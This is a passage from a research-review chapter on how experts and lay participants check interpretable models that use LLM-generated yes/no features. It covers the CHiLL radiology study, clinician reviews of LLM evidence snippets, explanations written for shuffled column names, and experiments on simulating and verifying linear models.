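*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends expert labels for 5–10% of the cases, but a fixed percentage works poorly for rare rules. Five percent of the 8,204 founders is about 410. A random sample of that size would contain about 31 yeses for the 3% rule and one miss, too few to learn much about either.

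An audit can also correct a rule's measured coverage. If the LLM answers yes for a share $c$ of cases, with sensitivity $s$ and false-yes rate $a$ (the share of cases without the fact that still get a yes), the true coverage is $(c - a)/(s - a)$. For the rare rule, that is (7.55 − 5)/(90 − 5), or 3%. If the audit put the false-yes rate at 6% instead of 5%, the corrected coverage would be 1.8%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), a study of online content moderation, notes that measuring a small false-yes rate takes many checked cases in which the fact is absent.

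If each rule were shown with its error rates, an investor would know which answers to check. When 98% of a rule's yes answers are true, she can reasonably accept one without opening the profile, but when only 36% are true, she has to check every yes that affects her decision.

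## Expert reviews of proposed features and learned weights

An audit can establish whether the yes/no answers are true, but only someone who knows the field can judge whether a question or a weight makes sense. Clinicians rated BC-LLM's concepts only for relevance, and the investor who wrote questions for Rule Forest didn't judge its predictions. In an earlier medical study, a radiologist did examine learned weights and individual cases.

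### A radiologist and 105 questions

In *CHiLL* (McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues, 2023), a radiologist co-author, rather than an LLM, wrote 105 yes/no questions to help sort chest X-ray reports into 12 categories, such as pneumonia, fracture and "no finding". One question was "Does this patient have an enlarged heart?" Flan-T5-XXL, an open LLM that runs on a single graphics card, answered every question for every report. A logistic regression then learned one weight per question for each category.

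The system can use a plain yes or no, or it can keep the LLM's confidence:

$$f = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

The graded version predicted better, with an average AUC of 0.889 against 0.828. A model using 30,000 word counts reached 0.952, but it had an advantage because a program called CheXpert had assigned the categories from the wording of the same reports. The radiologist's detailed reviews were of the graded version, whose values are as hard to check as the bird detector's 0.2 for a gray breast.

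To check the answers, the radiologist went through 50 reports and recorded which of the 105 features applied to each. McInerney and colleagues show the distribution of AUCs across the questions but give no average. They describe these AUCs as much higher than in their other test, which compared the LLM's answers about diagnoses with hospital billing codes. Fifty reports are too few to test the rarer signs. A sign that occurs in 1% of reports has a 60% chance of appearing in none of the 50, and the researchers had to leave questions about signs that never appeared out of the AUC results.

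The radiologist had also marked which questions should count in favour of each category. The researchers compared these marks with the learned weights using the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen marked question has a higher weight than a randomly chosen unmarked one. An AUC of 0.5 means no agreement beyond luck. The table shows seven of the 12 categories, with the number of questions that the paper lists under each.

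| Category | Questions listed | AUC | Highest weight on a marked question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged outline of the heart and great vessels | 1 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Pneumothorax (air between lung and chest wall) | 4 | 0.84 | Yes |
| Fracture | 4 | 0.74 | Yes |
| Pneumonia | 7 | 0.64 | No |
| No finding | 4 | 0.62 | Yes |
| Support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers | 24 | 0.49 | No |
| Lung opacity | 2 | 0.29 | No |

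The AUC was above 0.5 for ten of the 12 categories and averaged 0.67 across all 12. McInerney and colleagues write that the ranking of features in these ten "consistently agrees with expert judgement". That is a generous reading, because in seven of the 12 categories the radiologist hadn't marked the question with the highest weight. Most of the AUCs for single categories are also very uncertain, because they depend on a handful of marks. With four marked questions among 105, a random ordering of the weights would reach 0.62 about one time in five. The average is much harder to explain by luck, so the weights seem to follow the radiologist's expectations to some extent.

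The two low scores may reflect gaps in the marks as much as faults in the weights. Under lung opacity, the paper lists only alveolar blood and alveolar fluid (blood or fluid in the air sacs). Its questions about hazy, lobar and rounded opacities are listed under other categories. If the regression gave "hazy opacity" a large weight for lung opacity, few radiologists would object, but the AUC would fall. Similarly, the questions about feeding tubes aren't listed under support devices. The researchers acknowledge that the original marks weren't necessarily exhaustive, which is why they also asked the radiologist to review some weights after training.

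One person wrote the questions, marked them and reviewed the weights. Because only one radiologist took part, we cannot tell whether 0.67 is low or close to what two radiologists would score against each other.

### Three X-ray reports where something didn't fit

After training, the radiologist reviewed the 15 top weights for atelectasis, the partial collapse of a lung, and found that most agreed with clinical expectations. An exception was the negative weight on "apical lucency", a dark area at the top of the lung that suggests a pneumothorax. The weight should be positive, because a pneumothorax can cause atelectasis.

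McInerney and colleagues suspect that a pneumothorax is so urgent that a radiologist who finds one may not look for or record atelectasis, which is less important. If they are right, the weight accurately reflects what the reports say but not the condition of the patients' lungs. The weight could also be negative because the model has a separate question about a collapsed lung, which is the same reason a second exit could have a negative weight in the founder example. The radiologist's objection is medically sound under either explanation, but it doesn't show which one is true or whether the LLM misread some reports.

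In a second case, the model predicted edema, or fluid in the lungs, contrary to CheXpert's label. The radiologist began by looking for the model's mistake. The features with the largest contributions, "alveolar filling process" and "alveolar fluid", were true of the report. They could support edema, although they more often point to pneumonia or something else. The radiologist concluded that the patient should have had the edema label only after reading the report itself.

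The researchers chose this case because edema looked plausible at first glance, so it can't show how often such reversals happen. The factors from the decomposition helped the radiologist know what to look for, and they passed the check against the report, but they didn't settle the diagnosis. Someone with only the list of factors would have had good reason to agree with CheXpert.

In the third case, the model correctly predicted pneumonia. One of the features the LLM had found most clearly in the report was consolidation, meaning lung tissue filled with fluid or other material instead of air. Consolidation is a classic sign of pneumonia, and the radiologist had listed it as one, but its weight was negative. The prediction was still correct because other features outweighed it.

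This case would have counted as a success on a benchmark, but anyone reading the contributions would notice the odd sign. McInerney and colleagues call the weight a mistake. It may be one, but the model also includes questions about lobar opacity, segmental opacity and airspace filled with "pus, water, or blood", all of which overlap with consolidation. The overlap may explain the negative sign here too. Removing the question with the negative weight, refitting the model and testing it on new reports would help to determine whether the weight is a mistake. The researchers mention this as future work.

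### What four clinicians made of retrieved evidence

Some of the same researchers later built a system to help doctors in intensive care who have little time to read a patient's record. In McInerney, Flynn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reducing Diagnostic Errors with Interpretable Risk Prediction*, the same LLM goes through the old notes and asks of each one whether it contains evidence of cancer, pneumonia or pulmonary edema, or of risk factors that a clinician had listed. If so, it writes a short snippet of evidence. A smaller neural network gives each snippet a score $s_j$ for each diagnosis, and the system averages the scores of all $E$ snippets:

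$$\text{log-odds} = b + \frac{1}{E}\sum_{j=1}^{E} s_j$$

The baseline $b$ comes from how common the diagnosis is. The prediction decomposes exactly, as a rule model's does, but the snippet weights are recomputed by a hidden network for each prediction rather than fixed.

The system also shows a risk for each snippet, calculated as if it were the patient's only one. Suppose the baseline log-odds are −2, a risk of 12%, and one snippet scores +2. The system would show a risk of 50% for that snippet. If the patient has 19 other snippets that score zero, the snippet adds only 0.1 to the log-odds and raises the risk to 13%. McInerney and colleagues noticed that the displayed effects looked inflated and told the reviewers to judge mainly their direction, so the reviewers hardly assessed their size.

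Four clinicians, all co-authors, reviewed 24 patients. They spent about three minutes on each record and estimated how likely each diagnosis was before seeing any prediction. Then they rated the snippets one at a time. The researchers compared the full system, which puts the snippets with the most extreme scores first, with two simpler versions, one that sorted the LLM's snippets by the LLM's confidence and one that used raw sentences from the notes.

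| Version | Snippets rated | Useful or very useful |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 53 | 20 |
| LLM snippets sorted by confidence | 55 | 10 |
| Raw sentences sorted by score | 56 | 13 |

The counts are calculated from the percentages published for each clinician. The full system did best, although its lead over raw sentences could be due to chance. The clinicians' ratings also differed a great deal. For the version sorted by confidence, one clinician rated 5% of the snippets useful and another rated 50% useful, though the second reviewed only six.

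Some of the snippets that reviewers rated "useful" were wholly or partly invented. A clinician later checked 42 snippets that the LLM had paraphrased against the original notes and found five with invented content. One reported a bleeding colon lesion that the patient no longer had. Another reported a history of sepsis based on "R/O sepsis", a note to rule sepsis out. Reviewers had rated three of the five "useful", and those three were among the 20 useful snippets from the full system. Reviewers also recalled seeing four of the five in the record. They could have reopened the notes, but the instructions discouraged it, as lack of time would on a real ward. Their ratings therefore reflect whether a statement would matter if true, which clinicians are well placed to judge, but provide little evidence that it was true.

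The evidence changed a clinician's estimate in seven of 58 reviews. In two of these, the clinician raised the likelihood of a diagnosis that later notes confirmed. In most of the other five, the clinician raised the likelihood of conditions that the researchers' labels didn't include. McInerney and colleagues conclude that the system may help doctors miss fewer diagnoses but cause more false alarms.

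Some of the apparent false alarms may have been correct. In one review, a snippet recorded a history of CLL, a leukaemia, and the clinician moved cancer from "unlikely" to "very likely". The label listed no cancer, but an LLM had produced the labels from later notes. The clinicians checked only the diagnoses it had found, and confirmed roughly 80% or more of them. The number of diagnoses it missed is unknown, so a missing label is weak evidence that a clinician was wrong.

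The study measures agreement between reviewers on an easier task, judging whether a note states a diagnosis. All four clinicians judged whether eight of the diagnoses the LLM extracted were correct, and their Fleiss' kappa was 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The study can't measure agreement on the snippets or their scores, because no two clinicians rated the same version for the same patient.

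### Explanations written for the wrong columns

In *From Residuals to Reasons*, Rezaei and Krishnan (2026) created explanations that they knew to be suspect. In their system, an ordinary statistical model makes a prediction. An LLM then reads the cases with the largest errors and writes a formula to correct those errors, along with a sentence explaining the formula. One task was to predict how much protein a mixture of chemicals will produce. The LLM proposed that two ingredients, NAD and spermidine, reinforce each other, which fits the published biochemistry.

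The researchers then shuffled the column names and left the numbers alone. In one run, the LLM told the same story about NAD and spermidine, although the column called NAD now held folinic acid and the one called spermidine held a buffer called HEPES. The formulas still improved the predictions:

| Column names | Variance explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| Correct names | 0.648 |
| Meaningless codes | 0.571 |
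| Shuffled names | 0.487 |
| No correction, base model only | 0.412 |

When the outcomes were shuffled instead of the names, the corrections produced no measurable gain. When the prompt allowed the LLM to decline, it did so in four of five runs. The method doesn't seem to find patterns where there are none, but it can explain a real pattern with the wrong chemistry.

Two people without expertise in the relevant fields scored 230 ordinary corrections about income, school pupils and zoo animals from 1 to 5, without knowing which method had produced each one. Readability averaged 4.1 and plausibility 3.6, both slightly below the scores from a panel of three LLMs. The raters also looked at 100 corrections written for shuffled names and flagged 80 as inconsistent with the true columns, while the individual LLMs flagged between 55 and 69.

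Rezaei and Krishnan take this to mean that readers can detect the failure. The 80 flags would be stronger evidence if we knew how many the same raters would raise on correctly named corrections, since a rater who objects to four in five explanations regardless of their content would score just as well. When the researchers inspected five runs themselves, they found explanations that contradicted the true columns in three. If that share held for the 100, at least 20 of the flags were false alarms. They accept that the raters may over-flag and consider this the safer error, but expert reviews do little to validate rules if the experts reject sound ones as readily as bad ones.

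Readers also need to know what the columns contain to see that an explanation contradicts them, and that information is normally missing. A doctor or investor who reads a finished model has only the names that the developer supplies, so if a column is mislabelled, the biochemistry in the explanation will still look fine. Rezaei and Krishnan say that their audit measures readability and apparent plausibility, and that only an expert review could establish whether the explanations are correct.

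### What people could judge about 301 rules

Reviewers can examine a smaller share of a model as it grows. In *Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-Based Explanations Through Information Retrieval*, Umbrico, Coraci and colleagues (2025) worked with a model of 301 rules, extracted from a set of neural networks, that predicts arm swelling after radiotherapy for breast cancer. Each rule joins several numerical conditions, and several rules apply to each patient. Reading the whole model would take about five hours at a minute per rule, and the researchers doubted that doctors would fully understand the rules.

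They grouped the inputs into factors such as smoking or body mass index (BMI) and gave each factor a score for how widely the patient's rules use it. Thirty people, including AI experts and people from fields such as health care, saw three displays for each of four patient profiles: the raw rules, a radar chart of the scores and a list of the factors with percentages. The participants rated the chart and the list as clearly more interpretable and more useful than the raw rules. The AI experts' ratings didn't differ significantly from the others'.

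None of the 30 judged whether a rule or a score was right. The researchers themselves compared the top factors for the whole model with the medical literature and found them consistent. BMI ranked first, followed by the number of cancerous lymph nodes and the type of radiotherapy.

The scores have a flaw that the ratings could not reveal. They invert TF-IDF to favour factors that are common across the rules over rare ones. If all rules have equal length and coverage, and a factor appears once in $s$ of the patient's $S$ rules, its relevance falls as $s \ln(S/s)$ rises. With seven rules, this quantity is zero for a factor in all seven, which gives that factor the highest relevance, as intended. But it is 2.24 for a factor in four rules and 1.95 for a factor in one, so the published formula ranks the factor in one rule above the factor in four.

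The scores also have no direction. One patient's list gives smoking a weight of 77% beside the entry "never smoker", but doesn't show whether never having smoked raised or lowered the predicted risk. A doctor would need to know that to object to how the model used the feature. The rules do contain this information, but people preferred the simplified list.

### A radiologist's rules against rules from data

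In the studies so far, experts reacted to what a model had produced. In *Consistent knowledge discovery in medical diagnosis*, Kovalerchuk, Vityaev and Ruiz (2000) first elicited a medical expert's own rules through questions. They also used a second method to find statistically significant diagnostic rules in data, and used each method to check the other.

*LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination* (Kovalerchuk and Fegley, 2025) describes how researchers elicited a radiologist's rules for breast cancer, which used 11 yes/no features of a mammogram. These features can combine in 2,048 ways, and each combination requires two decisions, whether to do a biopsy and whether to suspect cancer, so a complete interview would need 4,096 answers. The researchers needed fewer than 40, in under an hour. They assumed that another suspicious sign can never make a case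 less suspicious. So if the radiologist would order a biopsy for one combination, the system can fill in the same answer for every combination with those signs and more. Grouping detailed signs under summary questions further reduced the number of answers needed.

The data-mining method learned from 156 cases. One of its statistically significant rules linked the density and volume of calcifications (small calcium deposits) to cancer. The radiologist had no such rule and considered the learned rule risky to rely on without further evidence. The radiologist's nearest rule also required the calcifications to have an irregular shape, a condition that couldn't be confirmed from the data alone.

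The researchers also tested the radiologist's rules on 30 cases, and the rules matched the same radiologist's diagnoses in only 18. In the other 12, the diagnosis depended on features outside the 11. An expert's stated rules can therefore leave out part of how the expert makes diagnoses, even if they sound prudent, as the extra condition does. If someone had scored a learned model by its agreement with those rules, part of the disagreement would have come from features that the radiologist uses in practice but neither set of rules contained.

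### When the expert and the model disagree

The rate at which an expert agrees with a model's weights doesn't show which of them to correct when they disagree. Suppose the model has the correct sign for 95% of its weights and the expert judges the sign correctly for 80% of them, with independent errors. They agree on 77% of the weights (0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20), and the model is right in about five of every six disagreements. If the two accuracies are swapped, they still agree on 77%, but the expert is right in about five of every six disagreements.

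If the model's and the reviewer's errors were independent, both would be wrong about only 1% of the weights, so their agreement would be reassuring. But their errors are probably related. If radiologists stop looking for atelectasis once they find a pneumothorax, a model trained on their reports learns the habit, and a reviewer who shares it may see nothing wrong. Features proposed by an LLM add another source of shared error, because the LLM was trained on the same textbooks the expert read. More reviewers would show how much experts differ and reduce the influence of one person's quirks, but they wouldn't correct a mistaken belief that all of them hold.

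Resolving a disagreement between an expert and a model requires a third source of information, and the studies contain several. For the edema prediction, it was the full report. For a model of hospital readmission, McInerney and colleagues fitted the regression twice, once on the LLM's answers and once on the hospital's diagnosis codes. Coronary atherosclerosis, a narrowing of the heart's arteries, was among the top features only when the model used the LLM's answers. They suspected that the LLM had answered that question badly. The comparison supports this suspicion better than an expert's surprise alone would, although the codes contain errors too.

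The mammogram diagnoses could be checked against pathology. Kovalerchuck, Vitaev and Ruiz (2001), in *Consistent and complete data and “expert” mining in medicine*, call a diagnostic system consistent only if its rules contradict neither the expert's rules nor a database of cases confirmed by pathologists. Confirmed cases can settle a dispute over the calcification rule if enough of them have dense calcifications without the irregular shape, because the rule's success rate can then be measured.

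The cases used to test a rule should also be new. *Validation of Results from Knowledge Discovery* describes a project that mined 80 rules from 62,219 abnormalities on mammograms. A radiologist read all 80 and picked out the interesting ones. High density of a breast mass appeared in 24% of the rules, so the researchers collected data from 180 further consecutive cases to test whether it is associated with cancer. The project used the radiologist's judgement to choose the question and the new cases to answer it. This was practical because one person can read 80 rules and pathology results arrive within days or weeks. An investor who doubts the weight given to a prior exit would have to wait years to learn how a new group of founders turned out.

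## Controlled experiments on what people can check

CHiLL's radiologist could say which weights looked odd, but nobody knew in advance which ones were wrong. In an experiment, researchers can choose the model's mistakes and count how many people catch them. They can also separately measure three abilities covered by the word "validate": predicting what the model will output, which researchers call *simulation*; noticing when the output is wrong; and making better decisions with the model than without it.

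Being good at simulation doesn't guarantee either of the others. Anyone who can add and read a conversion table can work out that the founder model gives 0.25 to someone with an exit and a top-10 degree, even if the exit was a distress sale.

### Apartment prices with the weights shown or hidden

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, measured all three abilities with a short weighted sum. In four experiments, 3,800 people in the US, recruited through a site for paid online tasks, estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. A linear model helped them. Its simpler version, in dollars, was

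$$\text{price} = 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - 260{,}000.$$

The contributions for an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet add up to $1,015,000. A sparse rule model adds contributions in the same way, but its inputs are yes/no answers instead of quantities, and its total is in log-odds instead of dollars.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Some got the two-feature model and others got one with six more features, including the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Within each group, about half saw the weights and half saw only the predictions. A fifth group had no model. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment. Both models had the same weights for bathrooms and floor area, and they gave the same rounded prediction for all but one of the apartments. So the four groups with a model differed almost entirely in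 how much of it they could see.

Each participant practiced on ten apartments with the true prices provided, then saw twelve new ones. For each new apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the sale price themselves.

People who saw the two weights were best at simulating the model, and those who saw all eight were worst, behind even the people who saw no weights. A typical scorecard in Griffin and colleagues' system also has about eight weights, although with yes/no answers participants would not have had to multiply.

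Better simulation didn't lead people to use the model better. On the ten ordinary apartments, people who saw the two weights stayed no closer to the model's price than people with the hidden eight-feature model. Participants would have been more accurate on average if they had simply copied the model. They reported slightly more confidence in the two-feature model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

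### A one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms

The researchers used the last two apartments to test whether people notice a large error. They could tell from the weights where the model would fail, because it adds $350,000 per bathroom no matter how few bedrooms an apartment has. They invented a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced at about $1.5 million.

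Participants who saw the weights corrected this price less than those who didn't. The published test statistics imply that their estimates stayed about $37,000 closer to it on average, while individual estimates varied by around $200,000. The effect is small, but it is the opposite of what people who build readable models expect.

A real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model predicted $1.19 million. Seeing the model's weights did not significantly change how far people's estimates departed from its prediction, though a separate analysis found that people who saw the weights estimated the price less accurately. People with no model estimated this apartment's price more accurately than people with any version of the model.

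A participant who checked each part of the three-bathroom prediction would have found nothing wrong. The apartment has three bathrooms, the model adds $350,000 for each, and the sum is correct. The error arises because the model leaves out the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so a breakdown of its prediction can't show that feature's contribution. To catch the error, the participant had to consider the apartment itself instead of the formula.

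The researchers varied the set-up in three further experiments:

| Experiment | Participants | Change in design | Did people who saw the weights correct the three-bathroom price less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | None | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten, to match the rest of the US | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | Own estimate of every price before seeing the model | No difference found |
| 4 | 800 | A warning about unusual apartments for half the participants | Yes without the warning, no difference found with it |

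In the fourth experiment, a red message warned people that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. It appeared for the three-bathroom apartment and for an even stranger one with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. The warning made people correct the price more and removed the disadvantage of seeing the weights.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the numbers on the screen distract people from the apartment itself. The warning's effect fits this explanation, but people may also take the high price as justified when they read that a bathroom is worth $350,000, and a warning that the apartment is unusual would make them doubt it. Either explanation gives developers a reason to flag unusual cases. In the experiment, the researchers already knew which apartments were unusual, but a working system would have to detect such cases and could easily miss a founder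 with a strange combination of facts that nobody anticipated.

Asking people for their own estimate first, as in the third experiment, is cheaper and needs no detector. It also let the researchers calculate how much people moved towards the model:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

Here $u_1$ is the first estimate, $u_2$ the final one and $m$ the model's prediction. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1 million and settles on $900,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. The average weight of advice was about the same whether people saw the two-feature model with its weights or the eight-feature model without them. It also didn't change significantly when the researchers labelled the hidden model "Human Expert".

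In a pilot for this experiment, participants estimated each apartment's price just before seeing the model's price. Those with the visible two-feature model began to give first estimates close to the model's, probably because they had picked up its weights from earlier apartments. An investor who uses a scorecard for a few months could absorb its weights in the same way. If a developer then asked her whether the weights look right, her agreement would partly reflect what she had learned from the scorecard. The developer should therefore collect her views before she sees it.

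The participants were laypeople pricing homes with one model, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues warn that results might differ with experts or other tasks. They also suspect that an overlap between features put people off the eight-feature model. That model gave the total number of rooms a negative weight, which compensates for the correlation with bedrooms but may look like a mistake. People would react the same way to the second-exit rule, which has a weight of −0.11.

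### Rules, weights and memory

An expert won't always have the model in front of her, so it's useful to know which kind of explanation people can remember. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) trained neural networks to classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous and wines as high or low quality, using six measurements for each. They approximated each network with a small decision tree ("rules") and with a linear model ("weights").

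The 340 participants were members of the public who had passed a comprehension test that another 300 failed. Each saw rules, weights or a random alternation of the two. In 40 trials, they predicted the network's answer, sometimes with the explanation on the screen and sometimes without it. Guessing would score 50%. Following the explanation perfectly would score 90%, because the researchers chose cases so that each explanation agreed with the network that often.

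With rules, participants' accuracy on the mushrooms fell from 78.7% when the tree was visible to 63.9% when it was hidden. On the wines, it fell from 74.8% to 63.9%. With weights, hiding the explanation made no significant difference on either dataset. Bin Rawshan and colleagues conclude that people internalize weights more easily than rules.

The wine results support this, since people who had learned from weights scored 72.3% without them. The mushroom results support it less well, because people scored only 65.6% even with the weights, so their scores had little room to fall without them. Rules may have worked better on the mushroom data because its relationships are less linear and its tree was slightly smaller.

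Earlier interviews with 24 students suggest that some people use weights by roughly multiplying and adding, ignoring small terms, while others remember only whether a feature counts for or against and look at whether its value is high or low. The second habit would carry over well to yes/no rules, because the reader needs to know only whether a rule holds and the sign and rough size of its weight. However, neither explanation in the experiment was quite a sparse rule model, because the rules formed a tree with nothing to add up and the weights applied to measurements rather than rules.

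In another 40 trials, participants had to change one measurement, by as little as possible, so that the network's answer flipped. People found this harder. On the wines, those with weights succeeded in 43.6% of trials and those with rules in 26.8%, while on the mushrooms the difference wasn't significant. The researchers' computer modelling of the responses suggests that people with rules just repeated an earlier change in about 43% of trials.

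Some failures were due to inaccurate explanations rather than participants' mistakes. An edit counted only if it changed the neural network's prediction, and the network's decision boundary often differed from the one the explanation implied. A sparse rule model doesn't have this problem, because the weights it displays are the ones it uses to make predictions.

None of these scores measures whether people noticed the network's mistakes. Participants earned a point for matching the network even when it was wrong, so a perfect score would require repeating any errors it made. The mushroom network was wrong on 22% of the test data.

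### The cost of more lines and more terms

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied how much work a longer list of rules creates. They had people apply rules about the food preferences and medicines of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. A rule might connect "rainy and grumpy" to dairy or vegetables. The researchers recruited 900 people and analysed the 367 who did well enough on practice questions.

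For each kind of rule set, the participants worked out a recommendation that fitted the rules, checked whether a given recommendation fitted, and judged whether changing one fact would alter the answer. The researchers varied the number of lines (2, 5 or 10), the number of terms in each line's conclusion (2 or 5), how many new concepts the rules introduced, and how often the same condition recurred.

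| Change to the rules | Extra time per answer, medicines | Extra time per answer, food |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 seconds | 1.0 seconds |
| One more term in the conclusions | 2.4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| One more new concept | 6.0 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| One more repetition of a condition | 1.9 seconds (not significant) | 0.9 seconds (not significant) |

New concepts have a clear effect in both settings. The paper's table and text are inconsistent on lines and terms. Once the researchers correct for the number of tests, the table shows significant effects for medicines, but the text reports them for food.

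None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told people to put accuracy before speed, and they think participants coped with harder rules by taking longer. They had also removed 59% of the people they recruited, mostly for mistakes during practice, so the remaining participants were unusually good at the task. The type of question affected accuracy more, as people were less accurate at judging the effect of a changed fact than at working out a recommendation.

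CLIPPER's typical models, with medians of 4.5 to 13.5 rules, fall mostly within the range that Lage and colleagues tested. Length alone adds little time, about a second per line. Undefined or specially defined terms add more. Participants were 8 to 13 seconds faster when a rule spelled out a concept than when it used a name defined elsewhere. This suggests that a developer should write "attended a university ranked 50th or better, and has had an exit" instead of "elite school and exit", at least if the reader doesn't already know the definition.

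Length doesn't necessarily make people more suspicious, either, as the plausibility experiments by Fürnkranz and colleagues showed.

Lage and colleagues asked participants to "verify" a recommendation by checking whether it followed from the rules, which is like checking that −2.6, +0.9 and +0.6 add up to −1.1. The rules were about imaginary aliens, so nobody could check whether the rules themselves were true.

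### Explanations that let a person check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations often fail to improve decisions because an explanation helps with a particular case only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. Knowing how the AI reached its answer is usually not enough.

Their main example is a maze. An AI claims that there is a way through, and without an explanation a person must either trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the path, she can follow it in seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. This works even if the AI is usually wrong. Suppose it is right with probability $a$, she can always tell when it is right, and she otherwise solves the problem alone with probability $h$. If the two are independent, together they are right with probability

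$$a + (1-a)\,h.$$

If an AI is right 10% of the time and a person is right 80% of the time, together they are right 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% of the time, which is better than either alone. Fok and Weld call this *complementary performance*.

The weights of a linear model don't let a person verify an answer the way a path through a maze does. She may become more confident for no good reason if the weights match what she already believes, and she can often explain away any differences. Even if she correctly sees that the reasoning is bad, the answer may still be right, so she has to solve the problem from scratch.

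Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from earlier experiments by whether the explanation allowed verification:

| Did the explanation allow verification? | Tasks | Person and AI together did better than either alone |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 5 |
| No | 24 | 3, all of which did so without the explanation too |

In 18 of the 24 tasks without verification, the explanation showed how important each feature was, as a list of rule weights does. These tasks include loan decisions, predictions of re-arrest and the apartment prices. The five successes involved mazes and questions whose answers people could look up or reason through.

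The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the tasks after the results were known, and the boundary between the categories isn't always obvious. The five successful tasks also differ from the others in ways besides verification, since they have definite answers and most of the others require a forecast or a judgement. Complementary performance is also a demanding standard. A tool that makes an average investor as good as the model can be worth having, even if investor and model together never beat the model alone.

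Fok and Weld also claim that for a single decision it hardly matters whether an explanation is faithful to the model. If they are right, the sparse model's main advantage over post hoc explanations matters little when an investor is deciding about one founder. But they limit this claim to single decisions, and they expect faithful explanations to help people find faults in a model before anyone uses it. The apartment researchers used the bathroom weight in this way, to predict where the model would fail.

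### What verification means for a rule model

Some parts of a sparse rule model can be checked as easily as the path in the maze, and others can't. If the evaluator LLM answers that a founder has had an exit and quotes the sentence about the sale, an investor can confirm it in seconds. But a false quotation doesn't prove that the founder never sold a company, just as a broken path doesn't prove that there is no way through the maze.

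An investor can confirm the two facts about the founder and check the arithmetic, but can't check the forecast itself, because her company hasn't yet succeeded or failed. Fok and Weld make the same point about predicting re-arrest, where factors such as age or gender may be related to the outcome but don't determine it.

Even once the outcome is known, a single case is weak evidence about the model. If a model gives a founder a 25% chance of success, we can't tell from her success or failure whether the estimate was right. Fok and Weld give the example of two loan applicants with identical records and identical predictions, one of whom defaults. Judged by outcomes, the lender was right to trust the model for one applicant and wrong for the other, although she had no way to tell them apart. Fok and Weld prefer to ask whether she relied on whichever was more likely to be right, herself or the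 model. Answering that for a rule model requires a track record over many cases.

Checking the facts can still improve a forecast. For example, confirming a yes to the rare rule raised a founder's chance of success from 15% to 27%. Verification removes the error caused by false activations and leaves the rest. Fok and Weld allow for such partial help, suggesting that a drawing of 90% of the maze's path would probably be enough because the person can finish it herself. Someone judging a founder can't fill in the missing part this way, because it hasn't happened yet.

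The argument is weaker against rule models when the outcome already exists, because a reader can check whether a news article is about sport or whether an X-ray report mentions a fracture. Rules could speed this up by pointing to the relevant passage, but their weights would add little, since the reader can judge the text directly.

### Doctors and recruiters with AI advice

Experiments with professionals have mostly used other kinds of explanation. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans in three conditions, one after another. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI and 87.7% with its predictions. Adding a heat map of the image regions behind each prediction raised accuracy to 88.5%, which wasn't a significant further improvement. The review rated this study as one of only eight, out of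 roughly 51, with a low risk of bias. Rule weights might do better or worse than heat maps.

The neurosurgeons' average doesn't show how they behaved when the AI was wrong. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* tested this with résumés. In one of its experiments, 143 students, nearly half of whom had worked in human resources, screened applicants. Some got AI advice, which was sometimes wrong, and some of these also got a heat map showing what the advice was based on. Wrong advice led to worse decisions than correct advice, and the heat maps didn't affect performance. Time pressure doesn't seem to be the reason, because this experiment had no time limit, unlike an earlier version that allowed 60 seconds per résumé.

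By contrast, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but every piece of advice in the study was correct, so people who agreed with all of it would have had a perfect score. The result therefore doesn't show whether the explanations helped people check the advice or just persuaded them to accept it. The researchers acknowledge that wrong advice could have a different effect.

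Response times are also hard to interpret. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, professionals who agreed with a model took a median of 38 seconds when they saw an explanation and 48 seconds when they didn't. The researchers attribute this to over-reliance. They may be right, but people would also speed up if the explanation made good advice quicker to confirm. Practice may also have contributed, because the cases with explanations came last.

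Clinicians' preferences are even less informative about errors. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* compares three kinds of explanation for predictions of whether a patient needs hospital care. In two think-aloud interviews, one experienced clinician spent longer looking at the patients whose outcomes the model had got wrong, and the other did not. The first clinician may have sensed a problem, or those patients may just have been harder to assess.

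### Testing LLM-proposed rules on experts

None of these experiments tests a classifier with LLM-proposed rules, but the methods for doing so already exist. A developer could take cases whose yes/no answers two readers have confirmed and plant faults in half of them, such as a false activation, a weight with its sign reversed, or the removal of a rule that had mattered. Experts would then say which predictions they would challenge and why.

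The score would mean little without a count of false alarms, as with the explanations written for shuffled column names. Some of the sound predictions should contain weights that look wrong but aren't, such as the negative weight on a second exit, because experts would see such weights in a real model.

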